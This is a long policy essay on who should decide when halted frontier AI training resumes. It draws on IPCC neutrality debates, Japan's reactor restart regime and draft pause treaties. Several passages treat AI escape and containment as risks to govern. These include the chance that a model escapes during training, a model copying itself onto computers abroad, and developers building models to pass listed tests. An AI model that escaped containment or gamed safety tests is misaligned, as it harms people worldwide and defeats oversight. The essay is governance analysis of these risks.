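As part of the Paris Agreement, governments asked the IPCC to report on how the world could limit warming to 1.5°C. Its 2018 report drew on computer models that calculate the cheapest way to supply energy and use land within a limit on emissions. Many of the results, called pathways, relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which nobody had tested on a large scale. In BECCS, farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, power stations burn the crops, and engineers capture the carbon dioxide and bury it.

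The report illustrated the options with four pathways. In the one with the highest energy use, BECCS would remove almost 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, about 28 years of emissions at the then-current rate. Energy crops would cover about seven million square kilometres by 2050, nearly the area of Australia. Another pathway used no BECCS because it assumed that people would need much less energy.

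Critics thought that the models had favoured BECCS by assumption. One such assumption is the discount rate, which determines how much less a model counts a cost because it falls in the future. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50, while removing a tonne sixty years from now will cost $200. (These figures are invented.) At a discount rate of 5% a year, the model counts the later cost as

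200 / 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ $11,

so it emits now and removes later. At 1% a year, it counts the later cost as about $110 and cuts emissions today. The right rate depends partly on how fast economies will grow, which is a factual question, and partly on how much weight people today should give to people in sixty years, which is not. A reader who sees only the cheapest pathway cannot tell that it depends on this choice.

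Mahony describes a similar complaint about the previous assessment. Oliver Geden, Kevin Anderson and other researchers saw the models' reliance on carbon removal as a way to tell politicians that their targets were still achievable despite years of inaction. Beck and Mahony argue more generally in *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* that assessments can bring some policies into consideration while obscuring others. BECCS has since appeared in more national plans, which might show that the pathways influenced policy, though governments would probably have looked for ways to remove carbon anyway.

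The sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist make a related criticism in *Part V* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). They found that the 2018 pathways assumed radical new technology but hardly any change in the economic and social order. They argue that when nuclear power and carbon removal appear in so many pathways, people will think the IPCC is advocating them. They acknowledge that the report called BECCS unproven and risky, but think it treated the risks as manageable.

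This criticism weakens the claim of neutrality more than the claim that the report was not prescriptive. The report showed how far the pathways relied on carbon removal and included one without BECCS, so a government that distrusted the technology could see an alternative, but only alternatives that someone had modelled. A panel advising on an AI restart could make the same mistake by assuming in every scenario that AI systems will soon automate safety research. Resuming early would then look much safer than if the panel had also included a scenario in which the automation failed.

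### Whether the IPCC should give advice

Some philosophers think the promise of neutrality is misleading and has harmed the IPCC, because people understand it in ways the panel's work cannot live up to. Mahony argues that the line between relevant and prescriptive differs between countries, and that people have to keep renegotiating it as the politics changes. He also suggests that an assessment in effect supports the existing arrangement when it stays neutral about, say, whether endless economic growth is desirable.

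Lidskog and Sundqvist want the IPCC to give policy advice. They argue that governments agreed in Paris that action was needed, and now need help with how to transform their societies. Several of the insiders Bremer and Wagner interviewed had some sympathy with this. They had sometimes felt that the findings clearly showed what governments should do, but the rule stopped them from saying so. Their frustration grew as governments failed to act. Bremer and Wagner interviewed only nine insiders, of whom five had worked on the physical science and six lived in Europe.

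Another objection is that seeking consensus can remove the most alarming possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but the range left out a possible acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea because its scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues objected that people responsible for coastal cities need to know about extreme outcomes even when these are very uncertain. The next assessment, in 2013, included some of this ice flow, and its range reached 98 centimetres. Bremer and Wagner's interviewees said that some individual models had covered recent climate extremes, but that the IPCC's summary of many models had left out the extreme results.

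This would be a serious fault in an AI panel, since an unlikely catastrophe may be the main reason for the halt. If nine members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 5%, a report of "about 0.1%" may describe the majority view well, but it leaves out the estimate that would matter most to a cautious official. The IPCC's principles provide for recording differing scientific views when members cannot reach consensus. A restart panel could go further and always publish the highest estimate any member holds, with the reasons for it and the other members' objections.

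The main defence of the rule is that it makes the findings harder for governments to dismiss. A delegate who has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily call it propaganda, and campaigners have used summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the text clearer. But governments can approve a summary and still withhold support. The United States approved the summary on 1.5°C in 2018, then stated that it did not endorse all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at a climate conference.

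Giving advice would probably make this problem worse. If IPCC authors recommended a carbon tax, a government that opposed the tax would have a new reason to dispute the chapters on warming. Governments that have ignored the findings might not follow the advice either. The rule therefore seems worth keeping as a way to leave decisions to governments, even though it cannot make the reports free of values.

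### Mapping the alternatives

*Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) proposed a way to discuss values openly without recommending a policy. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist, had co-chaired the working group behind the 2014 mitigation report, and Martin Kowarsch is a philosopher. They argue that politicians cannot set a goal once and then leave experts to find the best means, because the means have side effects, and learning about these may give people good reason to change the goal.

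Their main example is bioenergy. Suppose governments want to keep warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, and experts find that this requires a great deal of bioenergy. Large plantations might raise food prices, and clearing land for them might release carbon. Governments would then have to add food security to their goals, and might even reconsider the 2°C limit.

Under Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, researchers first define the problem together with the people it affects. They then map several policy paths, including the consequences, uncertainties and disputed value assumptions of each. The public debates the map, and politicians choose a path. Afterwards, researchers study what the policy did and revise the map for the next decision. Edenhofer and Kowarsch compare experts to mapmakers and politicians to navigators. The model resembles Pielke's honest broker but puts more emphasis on revising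 the goals.

A map for the imaginary company's restart might begin like this, with invented figures:

| Path | Chance of an escape | Other consequences | What someone choosing it has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume now with internet access | 1 in 500 | No further delay | Earlier benefits justify the risk to outsiders |
| Resume offline in three months | 1 in 5,000 | The model learns less about using live websites | Lower risk is worth a delay and a less useful model |
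| Stay halted for a year | None from this run | A rival may release a similar model first | Time for research is worth more than the lead |

Suppose a hospital's security staff join the public discussion and point out that a model trained offline will first connect to the live internet after its release, when it may be running on thousands of customers' computers. Preventing an escape during training would then be too narrow a goal, and the panel would have to add the risk after release to the map. The second path might still be best, but perhaps only with a supervised trial before release.

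Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that whoever chooses the paths has considerable power, and quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They want politicians and others with a stake in the outcome to help choose the paths, and they want the paths to reflect opposing political views. A 2024 thesis from Radboud University, *Climate science advice and values*, objects that giving policy-makers the final choice does not remove inductive risk, since someone still has to accept the "1 in 500" in the table. The approach is also slow. An IPCC assessment takes more than five years, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days.

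### The IPCC's successors in AI

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned what became Bengio's International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, and more than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A panel nominated by more than thirty countries and several international organisations advises the authors. The authors control the content, so no government can delete a graph from the report, though governments also haven't agreed to each sentence in it.

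The International AI Safety Report recommends no specific policies. It describes what general-purpose AI can do, which risks this creates and how well the available safeguards work. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave society unprotected. Bengio and his colleagues do not say which mistake is worse. Doing so would mean setting a standard of proof, so they follow the IPCC's example and leave the choice open. Their choice of subject is less neutral, because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities and offers less to readers who worry more about the everyday harms of older systems.

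In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its mandate includes producing an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's forty members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. They present their work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of meetings that the UN scheduled to begin in Geneva in July 2026. The mandate covers only non-military AI, which would be a serious gap if fear of an arms race were a reason for the halt.

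The UN panel has adopted the IPCC's rule but not its line-by-line approval by governments. The panel's members can therefore work faster and publish findings that a powerful government dislikes, but governments have less reason to stand by the results. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based, voted against the appointment.

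Neither body could easily assess a restart, because both mainly review existing research and the company holds much of the evidence about a halted training run. In OpenAI's October restart, a panel that relied on published sources would have had little to assess until weeks after the decision. To advise in time, its members would need access to the company's logs and test results, as METR's staff have had, and permission to publish what they found.

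### Three sentences about resuming training

An AI panel with such access, working under the IPCC's rule, could write: "If training resumes under the proposed safeguards, the chance of an escape is between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 (low confidence)." The rule allows this sentence because it describes what would follow from one option, and people who want to resume and people who want to wait can both use it. The panel would still have made some judgments, such as what counts as an escape, and should state them.

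The sentence "Keeping the chance of an escape below 1 in 1,000 requires offline training" is more doubtful. The IPCC often uses this form, for example to describe what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. If a government set the limit of 1 in 1,000, the panel is reporting what the government's own goal implies. But if the panel chose the limit, it has decided how much risk is acceptable and presented the result as a technical requirement. The word "requires" also needs checking, because a smaller training run with internet access might meet the limit too.

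The rule forbids the panel from writing "Training is now safe to resume", even though the sentence does not contain the word "should". Like a finding that 2°C of warming is not dangerous, it implies that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an official would reasonably take it as a recommendation to go ahead. If the legislature has set a limit, the panel could write that the planned run meets it.

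## What Japan's nuclear regulator declares when a reactor restarts

Whenever Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) clears a reactor to restart, it states that the reactor meets a set of standards. Shunichi Tanaka, the NRA's first chairman, declined to add that such a reactor was safe.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that about 160,000 people fled. Within fourteen months every reactor in Japan had stopped.

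Politicians made the first restart decision. In June 2012, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda and three of his ministers judged two reactors at the Ohi plant safe enough to run, using provisional criteria the government had drawn up in a few days that April. Noda told the public that the decision was his responsibility, and large crowds protested outside his office. The NRA opened that September. Until then, the same ministry had overseen both the promotion and regulation of nuclear power. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five expert commissioners with parliament's approval.

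### From application to restart

A restart now takes five steps:

1. The operator applies to the NRA, which checks the reactor's basic design, the detailed construction plan and the operator's safety rules against standards it issued in 2013.
2. The NRA publishes a draft report on the basic design, takes scientific and technical comments for thirty days, and then the commissioners vote.
3. The national government confirms its policy of restarting reactors that pass, and asks the host prefecture and town to agree.
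4. The governor and the mayor consent or refuse, usually after their assemblies have voted.
5. NRA inspectors check the finished work, and the operator starts the reactor.

No law requires the fourth step, as Katsuta (2017) points out in *Japan's New Regulatory Standards for Nuclear Power and Reprocessing Plants*. But the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy calls local understanding "essential" in *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, and since 2011 no company has restarted a reactor against a governor's refusal. Governors therefore have something close to a veto, though no statute defines what they should consider when using it.

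### Two accounts of the Sendai decision

On 16 July 2014 the NRA released a draft report finding that two reactors at the Sendai plant in Kagoshima prefecture met the standards. They were the first reactors to pass. Japan Today's *Nuclear watchdog says two reactors in Kyushu safe to switch back on* (2014) quotes Tanaka telling reporters that "we can never say there is zero risk". According to WISE International's *Japan's nuclear power restart debates*, he said that the assessment "does not guarantee safety" and showed only that the plant met the new standards. *川内原発の再稼働に反対する声明*, by the lawyers' group 自由法曹団, quotes him as saying that the NRA had reviewed whether the plant met the standards, not whether it was safe, and that he would not say it was safe.

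Both groups opposed the restart, so they had a reason to pick his most awkward remarks, but he said similar things to other audiences. In The Japan Times' *Climate that values safety tops* (April 2014), he called satisfying regulations "the minimum condition to ensure safety".

A reviewer certifies that a reactor conforms by comparing it with written requirements, such as the size of tsunami it must withstand. Declaring the reactor safe also implies that those requirements cover the dangers that matter and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

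Yoshihide Suga, the government's chief spokesman, gave a different account from Tanaka's on the same day. When a reporter asked about complaints that the government was pushing responsibility onto the NRA, Suga answered that the government left safety to "the expert judgment of the NRA" and that the operator would decide whether to restart (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2014). He contrasted this with "the Government making arbitrary decisions", much as critics had described the Ohi restart. On 10 September, the five commissioners unanimously approved the final report. Suga then announced, in a briefing published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, that the NRA had confirmed that Sendai "maintains the safety level required to restart operations". Lincoln Daily News quoted the trade minister, Yuko Obuchi, as wanting to restart plants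 "certified as safe".

Each could therefore assign responsibility to someone else. Tanaka said that the restart depended on a consensus among residents, local governments and others concerned. Suga said that the NRA was responsible for safety and the operator for the restart. Kagoshima's governor asked the government to put its policy in writing, and told the prefectural assembly that the plant's safety had been ensured. None of them both stated how much risk remained and called it acceptable.

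Both the government and the NRA accepted responsibility for safety, so the split between them was less clear than critics suggested. In the same July briefing, Suga also said that "The Government will bear responsibility for safety", and NDTV reported Tanaka as saying that the NRA was responsible for ensuring a safe restart. In answers for a public briefing that autumn, the NRA wrote that it had confirmed the level of safety the law requires for operation, but that safety is never absolute. The first part of that statement is close to what Suga said, so he could quote the NRA fairly and still reassure his listeners more than Tanaka was willing to.

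People on both sides noticed the gap. The politics professor Tomoaki Iwai told Japan Today that "no one wants to take responsibility for a controversial decision like this". The Hiroshima Peace Media Center editorial *Sendai nuclear power plant meets new safety standards* (2014) called the government's involvement "poorly defined". The head of the nuclear industry's association asked for a clearer process in *川内原子力発電所 1、2 号機の適合性審査の進捗に際して* (服部, 2014), published the day after the draft report.

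The local decision was political. Kagoshima and the host city, Satsumasendai, had both consented by early November 2014. Eight neighbouring towns and cities asked for a say but did not get one, although part of one of them, Ichikikushikino, is only 5 km from the plant. Katsuta thinks economic interests weighed more than safety. The plant's owner, Kyushu Electric Power, was losing more than $2 billion a year, and Satsumasendai received more than $12 million a year in grants. The governor later said he had consented in November to keep the restart from becoming an issue in the following April's election. He therefore timed his decision to avoid giving voters a chance to hold him to account for it. The first Sendai reactor started on 11 August 2015.

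The NRA has since officially adopted Tanaka's position. Its secretariat, 原子力規制庁 (2023), quoted a 2020 statement in which the commissioners limited their role to setting standards, reviewing whether each plant meets them, and monitoring it through inspections. They wrote that it was not their place to judge whether using reactors is justified at all.

### Judgments inside the standards

Somebody accepted some risk at Sendai by deciding which dangers the plant did not need to withstand. Its design does not account for accidental aircraft crashes, because the estimated chance of one is no more than one in 10 million per reactor per year. That cut-off is a value judgment, but at least readers can see it and object to it.

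There was no such figure for volcanoes. The NRA judged that the chance of a giant eruption affecting the plant during its operating life was "sufficiently small". According to Katsuta, the company's survey found that catastrophic eruptions at the Aira caldera, 53 km from the plant, had occurred roughly once every 90,000 years. If they occurred at random and always reached the plant, the chance would be one in 90,000 a year, about a hundred times the cut-off for aircraft, and about one in 3,000 over thirty years.

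The NRA had reasons to think the true chance was much lower. The last such eruption was only 30,000 years ago, the NRA had considered the state of the magma, and the operator would watch for changes and shut the reactor down early. Many volcanologists replied that nobody can reliably predict eruptions. An eruption of that size would devastate the whole island of Kyushu with or without a reactor, so people could reasonably disagree about how much the reactor would add to the harm. The phrase "sufficiently small" combines the estimate, the disputed question of prediction, and a choice about how small is small enough.

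The NRA's review does not cover evacuation plans. Governors and mayors write them, following the NRA's guidelines, and a council chaired by the prime minister endorses them. At a press conference in March 2016, published by the NRA as *田中俊一委員長による日本記者クラブの記者会見* (原子力規制委員会, 2016), Tanaka said that some countries require such plans for a licence and others do not. He also said that estimates of deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation ranged from about 500 to 1,500. So evacuation was one of the deadliest parts of the disaster, yet a reactor can meet every standard even if the local evacuation plan is poor. Kagoshima's governor declared that plans for people in hospitals and care homes need only cover the area within 10 km of the plant, instead of 30 km, which reduced the number of facilities covered from 244 to 17.

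### Courts that questioned the standards

On 9 March 2016 the Otsu District Court ordered Kansai Electric Power to stop two reactors at Takahama that the NRA had already approved. One of them was running, and no Japanese court had stopped a running reactor before. Takahama is in Fukui prefecture, but the 29 residents who sued lived in neighboring Shiga. Shiga's governor, Taizo Mikazuki, had demanded a say in Fukui's restarts, and the lawsuit gave some of his residents the influence that the consent procedure had denied them.

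The court did not dispute that the reactors met the standards, but it doubted that this was enough, because investigators still did not know exactly how the Fukushima accident had unfolded. It held that Kansai Electric had to explain why the reactors were safe and had not done so adequately. At Tanaka's press conference that month, reporters asked him about the court's criticisms that the standards did not fully reflect the lessons of Fukushima and that the state had a duty of good faith to include evacuation in them. Tanaka replied that the ruling did not identify any particular requirement as too weak. He said the NRA would keep its approach but might reconsider if the Supreme Court ruled.

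A court in Fukui had blocked the same reactors in April 2015 and called the standards "too gentle". JAIF, the industry association, reported that Tanaka defended the standards as the strictest in the world and said the ruling contained factual errors. He said he had kept repeating that nuclear power is not absolutely safe because he wanted to prevent a return to the "safety myth", the pre-2011 belief that a serious accident could not happen. He was sorry that this had not been understood.

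Higher courts are less inclined to second-guess the NRA. The Osaka High Court lifted the Otsu injunction in March 2017, and both reactors restarted within months. The Otsu ruling still shows that certifying that a reactor meets the standards does not establish whether the standards are good enough.

### Tsuruga 2, where the experts' answer was final

Under the 2013 standards, a reactor's main safety equipment must not stand on a fault that may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* reports that in July 2024 the NRA concluded that Tsuruga Unit 2 did not comply because of an active fault under the site. In November the NRA formally refused permission to restart, its first refusal under the new standards. A governor's consent could not have changed that result, and the decision did not require a minister to weigh the reactor's electricity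 against the danger.

The NRA has much more power to keep a reactor shut than to restart one, because a reactor that passes its review still needs political support. A reactor that fails stays shut unless the owner comes back with better evidence.

Even here, the decision depended on a choice about the burden of proof. The reviewers could not rule out that a fault about 300 metres to the north was active and continued under the reactor building, but they had not shown that it did. Had the rule required proof of danger, the reactor might have passed on the same evidence. Tanaka had warned in 2016 that evidence from deep underground does not always convince everyone. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, had also damaged its case by rewriting records of its drilling samples, which delayed the review. It plans to gather more data and apply again.

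### TEPCO's return at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, also owns the world's largest nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture. In reviewing TEPCO's application, the NRA assessed whether the company was fit to run a reactor, as well as its equipment. The Japan Times' *Japan's nuclear safety chief raps Tepco's attitude on Fukushima No. 1 crisis* (2017) reports that Tanaka told TEPCO's managers that a company too passive to lead its own clean-up "does not have the right to resume operation of nuclear reactors". Judging a company's attitude is much less exact than measuring a sea wall, and it is hard to reconcile with the NRA's description of its role as checking conformity, although an operator's attitude clearly affects plant safety.

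The NRA approved the basic design of Units 6 and 7 in December 2017, after TEPCO committed in writing to how it would behave. In 2020 an employee used a colleague's pass to enter the control room, and the NRA later found that intruder detectors had been broken for long periods. *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所に関する規制対応について* (2021), by the NRA's secretariat (原子力規制庁), describes the breaches. In April 2021 the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban on 27 December 2023.

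Niigata took another two years to consent, and its restart involved more public deliberation than any other. The prefecture had run its own reviews of the causes of the Fukushima accident, the accident's effects on health and daily life, and evacuation. Campaigners collected about 143,000 signatures for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected one in April 2025. In a prefectural survey published that autumn, about 60% of residents thought the conditions for a restart had not been met. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi still announced his consent on 21 November and asked the assembly for a vote of confidence, which it gave him on 22 December.

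Unit 6 started on 21 January 2026 and stopped a day later because of a fault in the controls for its control-rod motors. TEPCO's *2026年1月29日所長会見 所感* (2026) explains that engineers had found nothing wrong with the motors, suspected a mismatch in the settings, and had brought in a rival manufacturer for a second opinion. By June the reactor was running, and Yamaguchi counted 15 restarts among the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster. She also reported that Unit 6's used-fuel pool was 88% full and that Japan had no workable plan for disposing of the waste. A conformity review of a single reactor cannot determine whether the country should produce more waste.

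Niigata confirmed seven points with the national government before consenting to the restart. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) reported on 23 November that work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and that none of the improvements at 88 places on evacuation routes was finished. The reactor has been running for months without the improved roads that residents might need to evacuate.

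Unit 7 remains shut. On 26 November, Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported that its restart would slip by more than a year because TEPCO is late in building a backup facility meant to keep the reactor under control after a terrorist attack. The 2013 standards require such facilities but give operators five years to build them. Tanaka defended this grace period in 2016, arguing that demanding everything at once would have made the rules unworkable. In June 2026 the NRA's secretariat, 原子力規制庁 (2026), drafted a change that would start the five-year period when inspectors confirm that the main plant is ready for use, instead of earlier, when the NRA approves its construction plan. A reactor could then meet the standards for longer without the facility, though it would be no better protected.

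### Why a training run is harder to certify

To copy Tanaka's modest verdict, an AI panel would first need a standard for the training run to meet. The NRA wrote its standards in ten months, but it could draw on decades of reactor operation, several well-studied accidents and the rules of other countries. Frontier training has no equivalent body of experience and rules. OpenAI was still putting its own guidelines into practice when it resumed training in October 2026, and Anthropic has not said what its next model must achieve. If a company writes the standard shortly before the restart, a certificate of conformity mostly shows that the company met its own expectations.

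Containment is the best starting point for a standard on resuming AI training. Many of Japan's nuclear requirements specify what a plant must be able to do and let the operator choose the equipment. At Sendai, for example, a pool of water 1.3 metres deep is supposed to catch melted fuel, while some newer European reactors have a purpose-built structure for this. A containment standard for AI could similarly require that no model in training can reach the live internet and let engineers choose how to prevent it. Inspectors could test whether that requirement is met, but there is no accepted test yet for whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

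A reactor also stays much the same after the review. Its operator can replace pumps and raise sea walls, but the fault under Tsuruga will change little. Training changes the model that a panel would certify, so a certificate issued at the start of a run could be out of date before the run ended. The panel would have to certify one stage at a time, and the standard might need to change several times a year.

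Reactors and AI models also differ in the harm they could do. For Sendai, the NRA assessed a severe accident in which the power failed and the reactor rapidly lost cooling water, and estimated that it would release about a thousandth as much radioactive caesium-137 as Fukushima did. The NRA accepted that a worse accident could happen. But even Fukushima did most of its damage within one region, so officials could define an area around a plant and argue about who inside it deserved a say. Ichikikushikino lost that argument, but it could show how close it was to the plant. A model that copied itself onto computers abroad could harm people in any country, and a government that approved its training would be accepting that risk for many people it does not govern.

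## Ways to divide the authority to resume

A Japanese reactor needs the regulator's approval and, in practice, a governor's consent to restart, so either can keep it shut. Governments that had halted frontier training could divide the restart decision in the same way. Alternatively, they could set the criteria themselves and leave an expert body to apply them, take expert advice and then decide, or publish conditions and let training resume automatically once a developer met them.

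Suppose thirty countries have halted frontier training by treaty, and a company proposes a run whose safeguards have passed every required test. The treaty's expert panel puts the remaining chance of a catastrophe at 1%. Half of the governments think waiting another year would cause too many deaths by delaying medicines, and the other half would rather wait.

| Arrangement | Who judges what could go wrong and how likely it is | Who sets the standard of proof and the acceptable risk | Who judges whether waiting is worth it | Outcome in the example |
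|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to experts | Experts | Governments, in advance | Governments, in advance | Training resumes if the limit is 2% and stays halted if it is 0.5% |
| Expert advice | Experts | Governments, after hearing the experts | Governments, after hearing the experts | Depends on the governments' voting rule |
| Joint approval | Experts, though governments may disagree | Experts and governments, separately | Governments | Training stays halted while the governments are divided |
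| Automatic restart | Whoever wrote the list, in advance | Whoever wrote the list, in advance | Whoever wrote the list, in advance | Training resumes, unless the list includes a risk limit of less than 1% |

### How each arrangement works and fails

Britain has delegated interest rate decisions to experts since 1997, which has largely removed ministers' temptation to cut rates before elections. Ministers set the inflation target, now 2%, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. The Treasury can take the power back in extreme economic circumstances.

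A restart panel with a limit of 0.5% would have an equally clear task. It would refuse the run in the example, however many governments were tired of waiting. But nobody could check whether 1% was the right estimate, whereas anyone can see whether the Bank has missed its target, because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. A panel that wanted to resume could convince itself that the right estimate was 0.4%. The criteria may also go out of date, for example if governments set the limit before anyone knew that the next model could help to cure a common cancer.

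If experts only advise, governments judge the risk and the value of waiting when they make the decision. The expert panel could follow the IPCC's rule and describe each option without recommending one. The result depends heavily on the voting rule, because a simple majority would let sixteen of the thirty governments impose the 1% risk on the other fourteen, while a unanimity requirement would let one government prolong the halt for everyone. Officials who are willing to accept the risk may also dispute the estimate instead of saying so, as NASA's administrator seems to have done in 2006.

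Joint approval makes an unsafe restart less likely but a needless delay more likely. Suppose each body wrongly approves an unsafe run one time in ten and wrongly refuses a safe one time in five. If their errors are independent, both will approve an unsafe run only one time in a hundred, but at least one will refuse a safe run 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). The value of the second veto depends on the two losses in the threshold rule, *L* from an unsafe restart and *D* from a needless delay. If 2% of proposed runs are unsafe, the second veto reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.09 × *L* and adds 0.98 × 0.16 × *D*, so it is worth having only if *L* is more than about 87 times *D*. The official who thought a catastrophe 999 times as bad as a delay would therefore want it, but the one who thought it only nine times as bad would not. As with the senior leaders' vetoes at OpenAI, the second veto protects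 less than this if everyone relies on the same report.

If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, US stock exchanges normally halt trading for fifteen minutes and then restart automatically, without anyone ruling that the market is safe. The waiting period that Anthropic has adopted also ends automatically, after fourteen days. Automatic rules prevent a government from prolonging a halt just to hold back a rival's industry. But a list of conditions covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of, and companies can design a model to pass the listed tests. Someone must also certify that a developer has met the conditions, and if the wording is vague, the certifier in effect decides whether training resumes.

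The arrangements also differ in what happens when nobody can agree. A deadlock prolongs the halt under joint approval, whereas under an automatic rule training resumes unless governments agree to stop it. Governments therefore also decide who has the burden of proof when they choose an arrangement.

### Who could end the halt under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would create an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, to make policy by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body of specialists to monitor training. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term and could dismiss them. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions.

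| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either country's inspectors |
| Resume a run that the technical body has paused | Technical body | Either Council member |
| Exempt an activity, such as medical AI, from the limit | Technical body, if the Director-General considers it safe | Either Council member |
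| Raise the limit of 10²⁴ operations | Technical body, under the Council's oversight | Either Council member |
| Lift the ban on superintelligence | Council, by amending the treaty | Either Council member |

The technical body's experts have the most freedom over individual training runs. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, the body can pause a run "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed". The article does not define "safe", so the experts would also have to decide how much proof to require and how much risk to accept.

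The draft is less clear about raising the limit. One article has the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions, which would require the Council to act before anything changed, while others let the body modify the limits subject to the Council's veto. With that second power, the body could raise the limit tenfold every year and end the halt in practice without any government voting to end it. The Director-General can also change the limit immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. Scher and colleagues probably had stricter limits in mind, but the wording would also allow looser ones, perhaps to let members catch up with a country that was breaking the rules.

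Lifting the ban itself would require an amendment, which would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed. The amendment article does not require them to consult the technical body, so the United States and China could end the halt without any finding that this was safe. Other countries could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but would have no vote. A country that wanted to resume alone could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it still tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack its data centres.

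In the example, a division between governments would matter only if the two Council members disagreed, in which case training would stay halted. Scher and colleagues think the consensus rule protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. That protection may not last as long as the halt, which they expect might have to continue for decades. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and the halt could end if just one president agreed with China's leaders to lift it.

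During a deadlock, the halt would become less strict as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If research continued at that pace despite the treaty's restrictions on it, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. To keep the halt equally strict, the Council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either member could refuse.

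Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. But the details "remain open to debate", and the amendment article does not include them. The draft therefore specifies fairly well who can end the halt, but does not specify what they would have to know before ending it.

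### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, gives conditions for lifting a ban but names nobody to judge whether they are met. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants governments to ban superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The Statement covers only superintelligence, not all frontier training. It says only that the ban should not end before both conditions are met, so a government could keep the ban after that.

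This is a form of joint approval by scientists and the public. The scientific condition is hard to apply because every scientist in the example might accept the 1% estimate and still disagree about whether a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as doing it "safely". A vote among them would then measure their own tolerance for risk. Consensus on the estimate would be a better test of the science, but scientists may not reach it, since AI specialists and forecasters who argued for months in 2022 barely changed their estimates. A small group of dissenting scientists could also prolong the ban indefinitely, depending on what "broad" means.

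The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That describes the scientific condition well. The public condition goes further, because voters could reject superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. For example, they might not want machines to take over most human work.

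### Proposals to pause or pace development

Under the coordinated pausing scheme of 2023, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the relevant work and notify other developers, who would pause theirs. They would study the problem, add precautions and resume once they reached the scheme's safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions. In the version that relies on public pressure, each company would probably decide for itself when to resume. The decision would probably belong to the companies together in the version based on an agreement between them, to the auditor in the version where they all share one, and to a regulator in the version based on a law. No version specifies the thresholds. If someone fixed them in advance, the scheme would be almost an automatic restart, and the company in the example could resume because it had passed the tests.

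In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Such tools, including ways to verify what a data centre is doing, would be useful under any of the arrangements, but asking for them does not settle who would decide to use them or who would decide to stop.

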